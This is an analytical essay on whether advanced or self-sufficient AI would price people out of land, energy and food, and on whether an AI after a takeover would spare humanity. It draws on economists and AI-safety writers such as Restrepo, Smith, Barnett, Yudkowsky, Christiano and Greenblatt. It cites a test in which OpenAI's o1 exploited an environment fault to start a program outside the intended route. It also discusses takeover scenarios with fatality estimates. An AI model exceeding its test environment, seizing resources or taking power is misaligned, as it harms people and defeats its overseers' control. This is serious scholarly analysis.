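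Making zinc might not take up much of the AI's computing power. Once it had designed an automated smelter, it could run the smelter with simple control chips and keep its best hardware for spacecraft. Thompson's argument is stronger for work that machines can't yet do efficiently, such as repairing equipment in cramped or unfamiliar places.

Thompson also suggests that people could pay a self-sufficient AI to limit the harm its projects do to them. The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that if bargaining is cheap enough, people harmed by an activity can make a deal with whoever causes the harm.

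For example, suppose an AI would gain 30 by building over a valley, and people would lose 80. If they pay the AI 50 to leave the valley alone, the AI is 20 better off than if it had built there, and people are 30 better off than if they had lost the valley. Thompson adds that the greater the harm, the more reason people have to find a way to pay. He accepts that the deal works only if the costs of defining and enforcing its terms are low enough.

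The main difficulty is finding something to offer in exchange. A fully self-sufficient AI does not need what people produce and has little use for money that only people accept. People could offer it land or minerals elsewhere, but an AI strong enough to take the valley could probably take those too. They might still have something it could not easily seize or make, such as historical records or knowledge of their own lives, but whether an AI would value these depends on its goals.

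People may also be unable to pay enough even when an AI would accept payment. Someone who will die without a well would give up everything they own to keep it, but the water may still be worth more than that to the AI. Coase's reasoning is about deals that make both sides better off, and a poor person can suffer an enormous loss because they can't pay enough to prevent it.

Payments can also encourage threats. If an AI learns that people will pay it not to build in one valley, it has a reason to announce plans to build in another. Around the year 1000, English kings paid Viking fleets to leave, and the fleets returned for larger sums.

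A much stronger party may also break its promises. In 1851 and 1852, Indigenous nations in California signed 18 treaties in which they gave up most of their land and kept about 8.5 million acres as reservations. The Senate refused to ratify the treaties, and the nations lost their land without payment. Senator John Weller told his colleagues that some of the reserved land held minerals, and that the whole Army could not keep miners out once mining there became profitable.

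Paying an AI is more likely to work if it still buys chips and electricity from people. It could spend the money, and it would have to answer to suppliers and courts if it broke the agreement. A town might well persuade such an AI to build its data centre in a less harmful place by covering the extra cost.

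## Would people be safe if AI bought these inputs instead of seizing them?

An AI that bought its land and electricity would have to offer each seller enough to make the sale worthwhile. This protects sellers, but not everyone else who needs land and electricity. If the AI buys a lot, prices go up, and people who rent their homes and buy their food may not be able to afford them. Most people pay for these things out of their wages, so economists have mainly asked what human work would be worth if AI could do all of it better.

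### Comparative advantage

The most common reason for optimism is comparative advantage, mentioned earlier as a reason an AI might leave zinc production to people. The American economist Noah Smith gives a well-known version of the argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 Noahpinion essay that he reposted in 2026. He accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but argues that people could still have well-paid jobs.

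In his example, one gigaflop of compute (an illustrative amount) can conduct an hour-long medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth only $200. But the same gigaflop could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering in that hour, so using it for the appointment would mean giving up $2,000 to get $1,000. The human doctor has nothing nearly as valuable to do instead. So it makes sense for the AI to do the engineering and the doctor to see the patient, which together produce $2,200 an hour.

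Comparative advantage keeps the doctor employed only because the gigaflop can't be used for two tasks at once. If the hospital could get another one for a few dollars, it would use that for the appointment instead of the doctor. Smith says that comparative advantage matters when a producer faces a limit that others don't share. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one because the venture capitalist's time is limited. The limit on AI is compute, which human brains and muscles don't use.

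Many readers told Smith that he had underestimated how cheap compute would become. He replied that no amount of compute would make comparative advantage irrelevant. He argued that more AI would make society richer, and a richer society would find more valuable things for AI to do, so using AI for its least valuable tasks would still be wasteful. This seems right about who would do which job, but it doesn't establish how much the job would pay.

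*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, a reply to Smith from Am I Stronger Yet, raises practical problems. Explaining a task to a person might take longer than having an AI do it, and people might not be able to retrain as fast as the available jobs change. Most jobs also use something valuable besides the worker's time. For example, a delivery company might not want a human driver even for free if an AI would crash its vans less often.

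### When energy and land are the limit

Smith makes an important exception to his argument. People don't need compute, but they and AI both need energy. If companies could make more compute just by using more energy, they might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford fuel, manufactured goods or even food.

The doctor could then end up like the zinc worker whose land and water were worth more to an AI than the zinc. If the food, heating and land that support the doctor for an hour could instead run half a gigaflop, an AI company could pay up to $1,000 for them, and the doctor could pay at most $200. The doctor would still have a comparative advantage in medicine, but couldn't earn enough to live on.

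Horses, which Yudkowsky also used as an example, are the usual precedent. England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms*, quoted in Transport Geography's *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*. Clark writes that there was always a wage at which all the horses could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed. Smith thinks that feed mattered less because it was getting cheaper, and that the main costs were city land for stables and the time people spent looking after the animals.

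Smith also gives two human examples. Agribusiness takes most of the water in the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. In India in the late 1800s, farmers grew cash crops for distant buyers, and this probably worsened a famine that killed millions.

When Smith reposted the essay, he said many people had missed this part. He wrote that the economic danger is more that AI will "gobble up all the land and energy" than that it will take all the jobs. He repeated this in August 2026 in Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, calling it the real point of the original essay.

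He doubts that energy will become the main limit any time soon. According to a rule of thumb called Rock's Law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, while energy prices have changed little over the long run. So something other than energy must be making compute expensive, and most of those other things, such as extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, are of no use to households. Households are protected when AI buys things they don't need, but this protection would weaken if AI learned to build chip factories cheaply, which AI companies have a strong incentive to work on.

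### A wage equal to the compute a worker saves

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo works out where wages would eventually settle. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic. He assumes that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to do every kind of economically valuable work with a finite amount of compute. He also assumes that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

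Suppose an hour of a translator's work would take 50 units of compute, and that each unit produces 40 cents' worth of output when companies use it for something else. Hiring the translator for an hour saves 50 units, which are worth $20. No employer would pay more than $20, because it could use compute instead. Competition between employers keeps the wage from falling much below that. In general,

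wage = *A* × *C*

where *A* is the output from one unit of compute and *C* is the compute needed to replace the worker. If someone can do several jobs, *C* is the figure for the one that takes the most compute.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality. The economy can't keep growing unless bottleneck work grows with it, so AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. The economy can grow without more supplementary work, so some of that might stay entirely human. But this work would pay less than *A* × *C*, because at any higher wage compute would be cheaper.

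Restrepo explains that comparative advantage does not imply that people and AI should each specialise, with people keeping some of the essential jobs. In his model, AI is like a very large country trading with a small one. In such trade, the large country often makes both goods, and its costs set the prices.

Wages would also become a tiny part of the economy. If a country's workers are equivalent to 10 units of compute and its machines supply 90, then workers receive 10% of all income. If machines later supply 990 units, workers receive 1%, although each of them earns as much as before. Restrepo quotes an estimate that the world's computing capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second, compared with about 10²¹ now. (His current figure is already out of date, since OpenAI's site in Abilene can do about twice that with 8-bit numbers.)

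Restrepo argues that workers as a group would still earn at least as much as they did before AI. To prove this, he imagines a small group of workers moving to a zone without AI, where they would produce things the old way and earn the old wages. If they could produce more in the zone than outside it, they would already be working there in a competitive economy, so wages outside must be at least as high.

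But this proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo points out that if the economy also needs other finite resources, "the logic breaks down", because the zone would have to compete with everyone else for them. People who left to farm without AI would still need land, and they would have to outbid companies that wanted it for solar panels.

He thinks the danger is limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds in a footnote that even if it didn't, the total of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would still rise, and that people own those resources just as they own their labour. This is reasonable for humanity as a whole, but a tenant farmer owns no land and would not benefit from a landlord's higher rents.

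In *Discussion*, a reply to the chapter, Neil Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefits to workers "much less assured". They note that Restrepo's results would hold only if AI could replace materials, space and energy as well as labour. He also compares against an economy with no compute at all. Today's economy is already partly automated, and it is less clear that workers would gain from moving from here to full automation.

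### Could a worker outbid machines for energy?

Combining Restrepo's wage formula with Smith's exception gives a test of whether people could live on their wages, though this test is an inference that neither of them states. Suppose energy has become the only scarce input, and chips and robots cost almost nothing apart from the energy they use. Let *q* be the number of operations per second that one watt can run, and *E* the number of watts it takes to support a person.

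The person earns *A* × *C*, as before. A watt could produce *A* × *q* if a company used it for compute, so that is what a watt costs, and the cost of living is *A* × *q* × *E*. The wage covers the cost of living only if

*A* × *C* ≥ *A* × *q* × *E*

which simplifies to

*C* ≥ *q* × *E*

A person can therefore live on a wage only if replacing their work takes at least as much compute as could run on the energy that supports them. This condition doesn't depend on *A*, so it stays the same however productive AI becomes. In this limit, people might pay the $300 for a haircut that Smith expects in a very rich society, but the price of the barber's food would have risen just as much.

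Restrepo cites estimates of the human brain's computing power, giving the range as 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second in one place and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ in another. Abilene's chips and servers can run about 2.5 × 10¹² operations per second per watt, at peak speed with 8-bit numbers. The remaining question is how much energy to count as supporting a person.

| What counts as supporting a person | Watts | Operations per second the same energy could run |
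|---|---|---|
| The energy in their food | 100 | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| All their energy use, at a modest standard of living | 2,000 | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Solar power from the cropland that feeds them | 22,000 | 5.5 × 10¹⁶ |

The last row matters because crops collect sunlight very inefficiently. Masley, in *Data center land use issues are fake*, estimates that solar panels would have to cover 1,500 to 2,000 square miles to generate 450 terawatt-hours a year, an average of about 11 watts per square metre. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person, so solar panels on one person's share would generate about 22,000 watts.

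If replacing a person takes 10¹⁸ operations per second, that person passes the test in every row. At 10¹⁶, they could pay for their food and other energy use, but they couldn't outbid a solar company for the land that grows the food. At 10¹⁵, they pass only in the first row.

Small changes can also reverse the answer. People need energy for all 168 hours of the week but might work only 40, while chips can run day and night. Averaged over the week, a worker worth 10¹⁶ is worth about 2.4 × 10¹⁵, which is no longer enough for the second row. If chips became ten times as efficient, every figure in the last column would be ten times as high, and even a worker worth 10¹⁸ would fall short of the one in the last row after allowing for working hours.

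The brain estimates may be the wrong measure, because an AI needs only enough compute to do a job, which may be far less than it would take to imitate a brain. A pocket calculator can do long division with a tiny fraction of the operations a human brain performs. For physical jobs, the estimate would also have to include the energy a robot uses to move.

Today chips are scarce too, which makes a big difference. At Abilene's costs, each watt of computing hardware requires about $38 of investment. Replacing a worker at 10¹⁶ operations per second would take 4,000 watts, or about $152,000 of equipment. Over a five-year life that is about $30,000 a year, and electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $2,800. Someone working 40 hours a week would save about a quarter of this total, so Restrepo's formula gives a wage of about $8,000 a year. That is low by American standards but well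 above the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day.

If the equipment became almost free and electricity stayed the same price, the wage would fall to less than $700, which is below the poverty line. So in this example nearly all of the worker's pay comes from the shortage of chips, which is consistent with Smith's argument.

### How likely are wages to fall?

In early 2025 Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, guessed that there was about a one in three chance that human wages would fall below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100 years. His argument starts from a standard formula for economic output:

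*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ × *W*ᶜ

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *W* is land or any other resource that nobody can make more of. The exponents *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. In a competitive market, workers earn what one more worker would add to output. AIs that can do any job count as labour, so building many of them is like adding many workers.

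If labour and capital both grew a hundredfold while land and technology stayed the same, wages would be multiplied by 100⁻ᶜ, a fall of 37% if *c* is 0.1 and 75% if *c* is 0.3. Wages used to fall in the same way when populations grew faster than farming improved, which kept most people close to subsistence for thousands of years.

Better technology can make up for the shortage of land, as it has since the Industrial Revolution. Barnett thinks it might do so for many years after AGI, but not forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stopped improving, more AIs would mean lower wages. In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers died and labour became scarcer. With AIs as workers, the floor would be the cost of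 running an AI, which might be much lower than the cost of feeding a person.

Barnett also rejects the argument from comparative advantage. That argument shows that both sides can gain from trade, but a person can gain from a job and still not earn enough to buy food.

Soon afterwards the economist Philip Trammell argued in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025) that theory alone can't settle whether wages would rise or fall. He compares several formulas for output. In the three below, one person works alongside machines, and the wage is the extra output from a little more of that person's work.

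| How machines and people combine | Formula | Wage with machines worth 3 workers | Wage with machines worth 99 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| They still help each other a little | (√machines + √people)² | 2.7 | 10.9 |
| Machines can replace people perfectly | machines + people | 1 | 1 |
| Machines can replace people perfectly, and resources are limited | √(machines + people) | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Wages therefore don't necessarily fall just because a robot can do the same job for the price of some electricity. In the second row, the robots produce a great deal and their owners get rich, but the worker earns as much as before. Wages fall in the third row because the extra machines leave each worker less to work with.

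Trammell thinks this crowding is probably weak for now, because natural resources make up a fairly small share of the world's production costs. In Barnett's formula, that would mean a small *c*. But that share might become large if machines could turn almost any land into income. Trammell also describes how wages could fall without a land shortage. Companies might stop investing in tools for human workers because machines that work alone are more profitable. A carpenter's wage, for example, could fall because nobody was making good saws for people.

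Barnett said that Trammell's conditions for falling wages were almost the same as his own, and that he simply found them fairly plausible. Trammell replied that he wasn't taking a position on how likely they were. Trammell and Korinek later similarly concluded that wages could rise or fall, depending on natural resources, the direction of technical change and what happens when the whole economy expands at once.

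Barnett's figures are best read as one informed person's guess, because other people's estimates differ enormously. One host of the podcast Empiricrafting put a 70% chance on real wages being higher a century after AGI than today, and raised this to 71% after discussing Restrepo's chapter. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, mentions a comparison of economists' labour market forecasts that found disagreement in every direction.

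### Living on something other than wages

People could live well even if their wages collapsed, as long as they had another income. Barnett himself is optimistic for this reason. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that people would live on investments, rent and government payments. Their company, Mechanize, hopes to bring about full automation as soon as possible, so they have an interest in reaching an optimistic conclusion.

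Some writers compare humanity's future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and most welfare benefits go only to citizens. The minimum pension there is worth over $5,700 a month. AIs would be the migrant workers and all humans the citizens. These writers calculate that if American output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year.

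This calculation leaves out what the money would buy. If energy and land became very expensive, $150,000 might buy less food than it does now, even if it bought far more entertainment. The condition *C* ≥ *q* × *E* applies only to people who live on their wages, but anyone with a fixed income would face the same price increases.

Owning land would be better protection, since its price would rise along with the price of everything that depends on it. Suppose one family owns its farm, another rents a similar one, and an AI offers ten times the usual rent for each. The owners can accept and live comfortably on the rent, or refuse and keep growing their own food. The tenants have to leave when their lease ends, and every other farm nearby may have become just as expensive.

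Barnett and colleagues accept that people who own almost nothing might "perhaps even starve", but think the risk is small for citizens of rich democracies. Rich countries have spent a growing share of their income on welfare for about a century, even though many wealthy people would have preferred lower taxes. Trammell adds that governments might redistribute more after full automation, because taxing the owners of robots wouldn't reduce how much the robots work.

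Both points are reasonable, but they depend on governments that can tax whoever owns the machines. They also offer little to a landless labourer in a poor country whose government collects hardly any tax from AI companies. Smith assumes throughout his essay that people own the AI and receive its profits, and he lists as a separate worry that AI might come to own itself. If an AI spent its earnings only on more chips and power stations, it would pay people for land and materials but give them no dividends.

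### Starving amid lawful trade

Amartya Sen showed in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that people can starve while markets work and nobody steals anything. Some people can go hungry even when there is enough food, because people eat what they can grow, buy, or claim from the state. Sen uses the term "exchange entitlement" for the range of things a person can get in exchange for what they own, including their labour. It can collapse even when the harvest is good, for example because other people have become richer and bid up the price of food.

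Sen's main example is the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people, according to Osmani's *The Entitlement Approach to Famine*. Sen called it a "boom famine". The government was printing money to help pay for the war and spending heavily on military construction in Bengal. Soldiers and workers in war industries had more money to spend on food, and most people in Calcutta could buy it at subsidised prices. The price of rice more than doubled in a year. Farm labourers' wages did not keep up, so a day's work bought much less rice.

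A survey of villages in Faridpur district found that 52% of farm labourers' families became destitute, compared with 29% of all families and 18% of peasant and sharecropper families. Sharecroppers were often no richer than labourers in normal times, but they received part of the crop instead of a wage and could eat it whatever its market price.

The authorities restricted trade in Bengal by banning provinces from exporting rice to one another, which kept out cheaper supplies from Bengal's neighbours. Traders and farmers also held back rice because they expected to sell it for more later. But most of the transactions that priced labourers out of the market were legal, and Sen argues that starvation deaths can result from the law being followed.

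Bowbrick disputes Sen's account in *How Sen's Theory Can Cause Famines*, accusing him of misrepresenting his sources in more than thirty places. Bowbrick also argues that no group could have eaten enough extra food to leave millions of others starving, so there must have been a serious shortage of rice. If that is correct, Bengal is a weaker example of starvation amid plenty than Sen thought. In *Ingredients of Famine Analysis*, also from 1981, Sen made the broader claim that famines often happen without any significant fall in food per person.

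Bowbrick argues that a rich person can eat only so much rice. That limit wouldn't apply to an AI that wanted more compute, which could use as much land and energy as it could pay for. It could bid for a rice field just to use the land.

Sen also thinks that rich countries with millions of people out of work avoid famines because those people can claim benefits, not because the countries are rich on average. This supports Barnett and colleagues' hope that welfare could replace wages, but it also means the protection comes from the state, not the market. Am I Stronger Yet makes the same criticism of Smith, arguing that once people and AI compete for the same resources, Smith is no longer claiming that economics guarantees people a living, but that governments wouldn't let them starve.

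### What today's buyers are doing to prices

So far companies, not AIs, are buying the land, electricity and chips. These companies answer to shareholders and customers, and people use most of what their data centres produce. The effect of their purchases on prices is still a useful guide to what happens when a new buyer needs a lot of something that households also need.

The clearest effect is on memory chips. AI orders and supply agreements now take up about half of the available memory capacity, according to the market researcher IDC (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, December 2026). IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise by about 29% in 2026, and shipments of phones and computers to fall by about 14%. It expects companies to sell about 180 million phones for under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.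 People who can afford only a cheap phone are therefore likely to lose the most, although nobody has taken anything from them. But phones are less essential than food, and most people can keep an old one for another year.

Electricity is harder to judge. Crooked Timber's *AI Electricity use* (2026) estimates that generative AI used about 1% of American electricity in 2025 and will use about 2% by 2030, which the country could supply with a few more large power stations. Smith says data centres already use more than 7%. Both figures can be right because most data centres also do other work, such as storing files and running websites.

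A small national share can still be a problem locally, because data centres tend to cluster in a few places and utilities sometimes pass the cost of new lines and power stations on to existing customers. The largest measured effect is in the PJM electricity market, which covers all or part of 13 eastern states, including the many data centres of northern Virginia. Power companies there bid in auctions to be paid for having generators ready when people need them. In the July 2024 auction, the price rose from about $29 to about $270 per megawatt per day. The market's independent monitor calculated that data centres, including some not yet built, had added about $9.3 billion to the total cost.

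Prices did rise, but the $9.3 billion figure depends on an estimate of what would have happened without data centres. Their effect on household bills across the country is more disputed. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that states where electricity demand had grown fastest tended to have smaller price rises. Utilities could spread the cost of the existing grid over more sales. This pattern might not hold once a region ran out of spare capacity and had to build a lot more.

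There is little sign so far that data centres are making food more expensive. Masley, quoted in Willison (2026), writes that American farmers sold an area the size of Colorado between 2000 and 2024, and grew more food than ever on the rest. That area is 77 times all the land that data centres are likely to occupy in 2028. Solar panels need much more space than the data centres themselves. Patel (2026), in *The desert may be worth more than farmland once you price compute*, reports a rough calculation that ten acres of panels could power a megawatt of AI chips. But solar panels don't need good soil, so a company with a choice would probably buy cheap desert before it bid for farmland.

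### Keeping enough for people

Smith suggests two ways to keep AI from pricing people out. Governments could redistribute the income from AI or reserve enough natural resources for people. Redistribution is more flexible, but payments would have to rise as fast as the price of energy and land. With reserved resources, a family entitled to a certain amount of electricity would get it however much an AI was willing to pay.

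Many American voters already want to restrict data centres, mostly for more immediate reasons. In polls for Heatmap News, the share of people who would support a data centre near their home fell from 43% in August 2025 to 21% about a year later. A Gallup poll in 2026 found that 71% of Americans opposed having one in their area, a larger share than has ever opposed a nuclear power plant. Opponents mentioned water, energy use and higher bills. According to Noahpinion, New York stopped new data centre construction in July 2026 and Texas did the same in August.

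On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026).

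These votes are good evidence that people object to data centres, but not that data centres have raised their bills, since voters can be wrong about why prices rise. They also show that a willing buyer and seller aren't always enough for a sale to go ahead. A company can offer a farmer ten times what a field is worth and still not get permission to build on it.

Smith supports limits on data centres in the long run, but thinks a broad ban now would do serious damage, because spending on them is the main thing keeping the American economy growing. Many people would lose their jobs, and retirement savings would lose value. As an economy comes to depend more on building for AI, voters lose more by stopping it.

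## Is there enough matter and energy for both AI and people?

People and AI would have less to compete over if AI got its energy and materials from places where nobody lives. Those places hold far more of both than people have ever used, so some writers expect advanced AI to leave people alone simply because it will have better sources elsewhere.

### The case for plenty

The Earth catches very little of the Sun's light. To find the fraction, divide the area of the Earth's disc by the area of a sphere around the Sun that reaches as far as the Earth:

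π*R*² / 4π*d*² = *R*² / 4*d*²

The Earth's radius is about 6,370 kilometres and its distance from the Sun is about 150 million kilometres, so it intercepts roughly 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put the world's energy use at 633 exajoules a year, an average of 2 × 10¹³ watts. The sunlight that reaches the Earth is more than 8,000 times that.

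Matter is plentiful too. The asteroid belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms. People now mine and harvest around 100 billion tonnes of material a year, so at that rate the belt would last them more than 20 million years.

Tipler (2015), a mathematical physicist, concludes in *AI's Will Save Us All* that people have no reason to fear AI. He writes that people are adapted to a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AIs will have the whole universe to expand into. He predicts that AIs "will leave the Earth, and never look back", much as most people left the East African Rift Valley, where humans originated.

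The comparison doesn't help Tipler much, because millions of people still live along the Rift Valley, and Kenya gets a large share of its electricity from geothermal power stations there. He also suggests that AIs may take other planets apart. He expects them to spare Earth partly because they will have a non-violent, scientific attitude, but he gives little argument for this.

The optimistic case doesn't require AIs to be peaceful, as long as space suits machines better than the Earth does. In a suitable orbit, a solar panel gets almost constant sunlight of about 1,360 watts per square metre. A panel that turned a fifth of that into electricity would produce about 270 watts per square metre, several times its average on the ground. Cooling is harder than people sometimes suppose, because a computer in a vacuum can only lose heat by radiating it. A flat radiator at 27°C gives off about 460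 watts per square metre from each side. A one-gigawatt data centre would therefore need nearly four square kilometres of panels and at least one of radiators, which is a lot to launch but might be easy for an AI with factories in space.

Nachtrieb and Smith report that SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres. SpaceX gave as a main reason progress towards a "Kardashev Type II" civilisation, one that uses the whole output of its star. Nachtrieb and Smith call solar collectors in space the obvious next step if AI's demand for energy keeps growing. (Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company.) The first hardware for data centres in space was a satellite that the startup Starcloud launched in November 2025. It carried one Nvidia H100 chip, while OpenAI's site in Abilene has about 400,000 newer ones.

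Deep rock is another place that people hardly use. The deepest hole ever drilled goes down about 12 kilometres, less than a five-hundredth of the way to the centre of the Earth. An AI that put its computers far below ground could leave the surface to people.

Computers deep underground would be hard to cool, because rock gets roughly 25°C hotter with each kilometre of depth. Their heat would also eventually reach the surface, where people live. The Earth's own heat would not power them for long. Radioactivity inside the Earth supplies about 0.074 watts per square metre of surface, according to *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024). That is about 4 × 10¹³ watts over the whole planet, only twice what people already use.

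### Sparing the Earth would still cost something

Yudkowsky accepts that the solar system is big but denies that this makes people safe. He imagines superintelligences building a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors that captures all of the Sun's light. If they left a gap so that Earth still had sunlight, they would lose 4.5 parts in ten billion of their energy income. For the French businessman Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of about $170 billion, the same fraction is $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger that much, but that doesn't mean he will.

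Arnault does give money away. His family and company pledged €200 million towards rebuilding Notre-Dame after the 2019 fire. This fits Yudkowsky's argument, since Arnault presumably gave because he cared about the cathedral and not just because he could afford it. Stealing $77 might be a fairer comparison, because people already have the sunlight and an AI would be taking it from them. Most rich people would refuse to steal even a small sum from a stranger, but an AI with no concern for people would make no distinction between taking the light and declining to give it.

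Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did care about people, it wouldn't need a large solar system to look after them. A human body uses about 100 watts, so everyone alive uses about 800 gigawatts in total, or five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing food takes much more sunlight, but the amount reaching the Earth would still be ample.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares respond to Tipler by accepting that an AI might find it easier to cool computers in space or collect sunlight in the asteroid belt, but they point out that it could do that and strip the Earth as well. Their theorem on indifferent agents implies that the AI would leave the Earth alone only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded.

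Burning everything that lives on land would release about 1.5 × 10²² joules. People would take about 24 years to use that much energy at today's rate, while the Sun gives it off in 40 millionths of a second. The estimate assumes about 150 million square kilometres of land, with plants and other living things that hold around 10⁸ joules of chemical energy per square metre. Each square metre receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, so it takes about ten days to receive as much energy as the living things on it hold.

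An AI with a Dyson sphere would gain almost nothing by burning forests, but one still building its first factories might gain quite a lot. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that even a small early gain could be worth having, because the AI could send out probes sooner and reach galaxies that would otherwise move too far away.

The Earth's surface also has useful matter. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that an AI short of compute might level cities to make room for data centres and build them from the cities' materials. People have already refined the metal in buildings and cars. Melting scrap aluminium, for example, takes about a twentieth of the energy needed to make aluminium from ore.

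People use poorer places even when better ones exist. Asteroids contain enormous amounts of metal, but companies mine it in Australia because Australia is easier to reach. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that people live on the Earth's surface but also put satellites above it. An AI based underground or in orbit might likewise find uses for the surface.

Yudkowsky doubts that an AI would stop at a few gigawatts, because a developer whose AI settled for one solar panel in the woods would call it a failure and build another. He also cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. o1 was supposed to break into a program, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model searched the network, found a second fault that let it start a new copy of the program, and had the copy print the answer. Yudkowsky argues that training models on hard problems makes them persistent, and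 that companies will keep doing this because persistent models make more money.

The model in the test did persist, but at a task that people had set, using compute it already had. An AI could work just as hard on a cure for cancer and have no use for more energy once it had found one. Yudkowsky also argues that training may leave an AI with a jumble of uncontrolled goals, at least one of which would probably always benefit from a little more energy.

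### How little concern might be enough

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same kind of messy preferences. In a comment on Soares's post, he argues that an AI with such preferences could easily end up caring a little about the civilisation that created it, and that a little might be enough because sparing people would take so little of the AI's resources. He guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources by killing people. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year. Christiano says most societies would willingly spend much more than that on goals such as preserving nature or respecting gods that they are fairly sure don't exist.

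He thinks an AI that spared people would mainly lose time. It would have to expand a little more slowly to keep the Earth livable, and he guesses this would delay it by about a month.

A rough calculation supports the idea that a month's delay matters very little in the long run. Because the universe is expanding, a probe leaving today could never reach a galaxy more than about 16.5 billion light years away, and this limit shrinks by about one light year a year. Volume is proportional to the cube of distance, so a year's delay loses about 3 parts in 16.5 billion of the reachable universe, or roughly 2 parts in 10 billion. A month's delay loses about 1.5 parts in 100 billion, which is within Christiano's range, and a century's loses about 2 parts in 100 million.

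Ryan Greenblatt reaches similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He estimates that preserving the Earth would probably use less than a billionth of an AI's long-run resources. Keeping people alive in a shelter while industry boiled the oceans would use less, and scanning their brains and keeping them only as software would use less still, perhaps a trillionth. So an AI that cared very slightly about people might save their lives but not much else.

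An AI might also preserve people because others care about them. Greenblatt suggests that an AI might expect to meet aliens who would reward it for having kept people alive. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, though he notes that most people who ask why an AI would kill them are not thinking of this.

A small risk to an AI could protect people just as a small concern for them could. Suppose killing everyone would add a billionth to the AI's resources but carry a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything. The expected loss would be a thousand times the gain. But leaving people alone carries risks too. Soares argues that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and that taking them apart would be easier than guarding against this. Another commenter replied that assigning several superintelligent police officers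 to every person would use far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources.

The AI loses little by waiting only if it is patient. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9, as in the earlier taxation example, would count a month's delay as a loss of nearly 1%, hundreds of millions of times what the galaxies lost to the delay are worth to a patient AI. Greenblatt thinks impatience is one of the main reasons slight concern might not be enough.

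Competition could give even a patient AI a reason not to delay. Suppose two AIs have industries of equal size that double every year. If one pauses for a month to protect people, it will be about 6% smaller than its rival from then on, which could matter a great deal in a war. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

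An AI might also fail to act on such a slight preference, much as people forget small good intentions. If a single careless decision could make the Earth uninhabitable, an AI that remembered people 99% of the time would almost certainly kill them over the course of a thousand such decisions.

Soares doubts that an AI would care about people in the right way. He thinks it would be almost as hard to make an AI care slightly about people as to give it good values in general. An AI that cared about something resembling people might replace them with a version it preferred. He compares this to people who set out to preserve nature but then change it to stop wild animals from suffering. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, similarly argues that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, and that there are many ways to have slightly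 human-like preferences that would do people no good.

This objection is serious because an AI's vague concern could be for many things other than the people now alive. But people would stand out from trillions of other objects to an AI that had learned from their writing and worked for them. Greenblatt adds that their prominence in its training could give it preferences that harm them, though he thinks this is unlikely.

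Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least slight concern for people, and about a 70% chance that it would have such concern and that this would be enough. A reader who shared many of his intuitions put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10–15%. Greenblatt guesses overall that if AIs seized power against their developers' intentions, about half of all people would die, and there would be a one in four chance of extinction. These estimates include deaths during the takeover itself as well as deaths from industrial growth. He describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. Nobody has yet found a good way to narrow the range of estimates.

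### The Earth's resources are the nearest

The argument about how much an AI would give up compares the Earth with everything the AI might one day have. But at first the AI would have only what it could reach from the Earth, where people built it.

| What the AI can use | The Earth's sunlight as a share of it |
|---|---|
| The sunlight that reaches the Earth | All of it |
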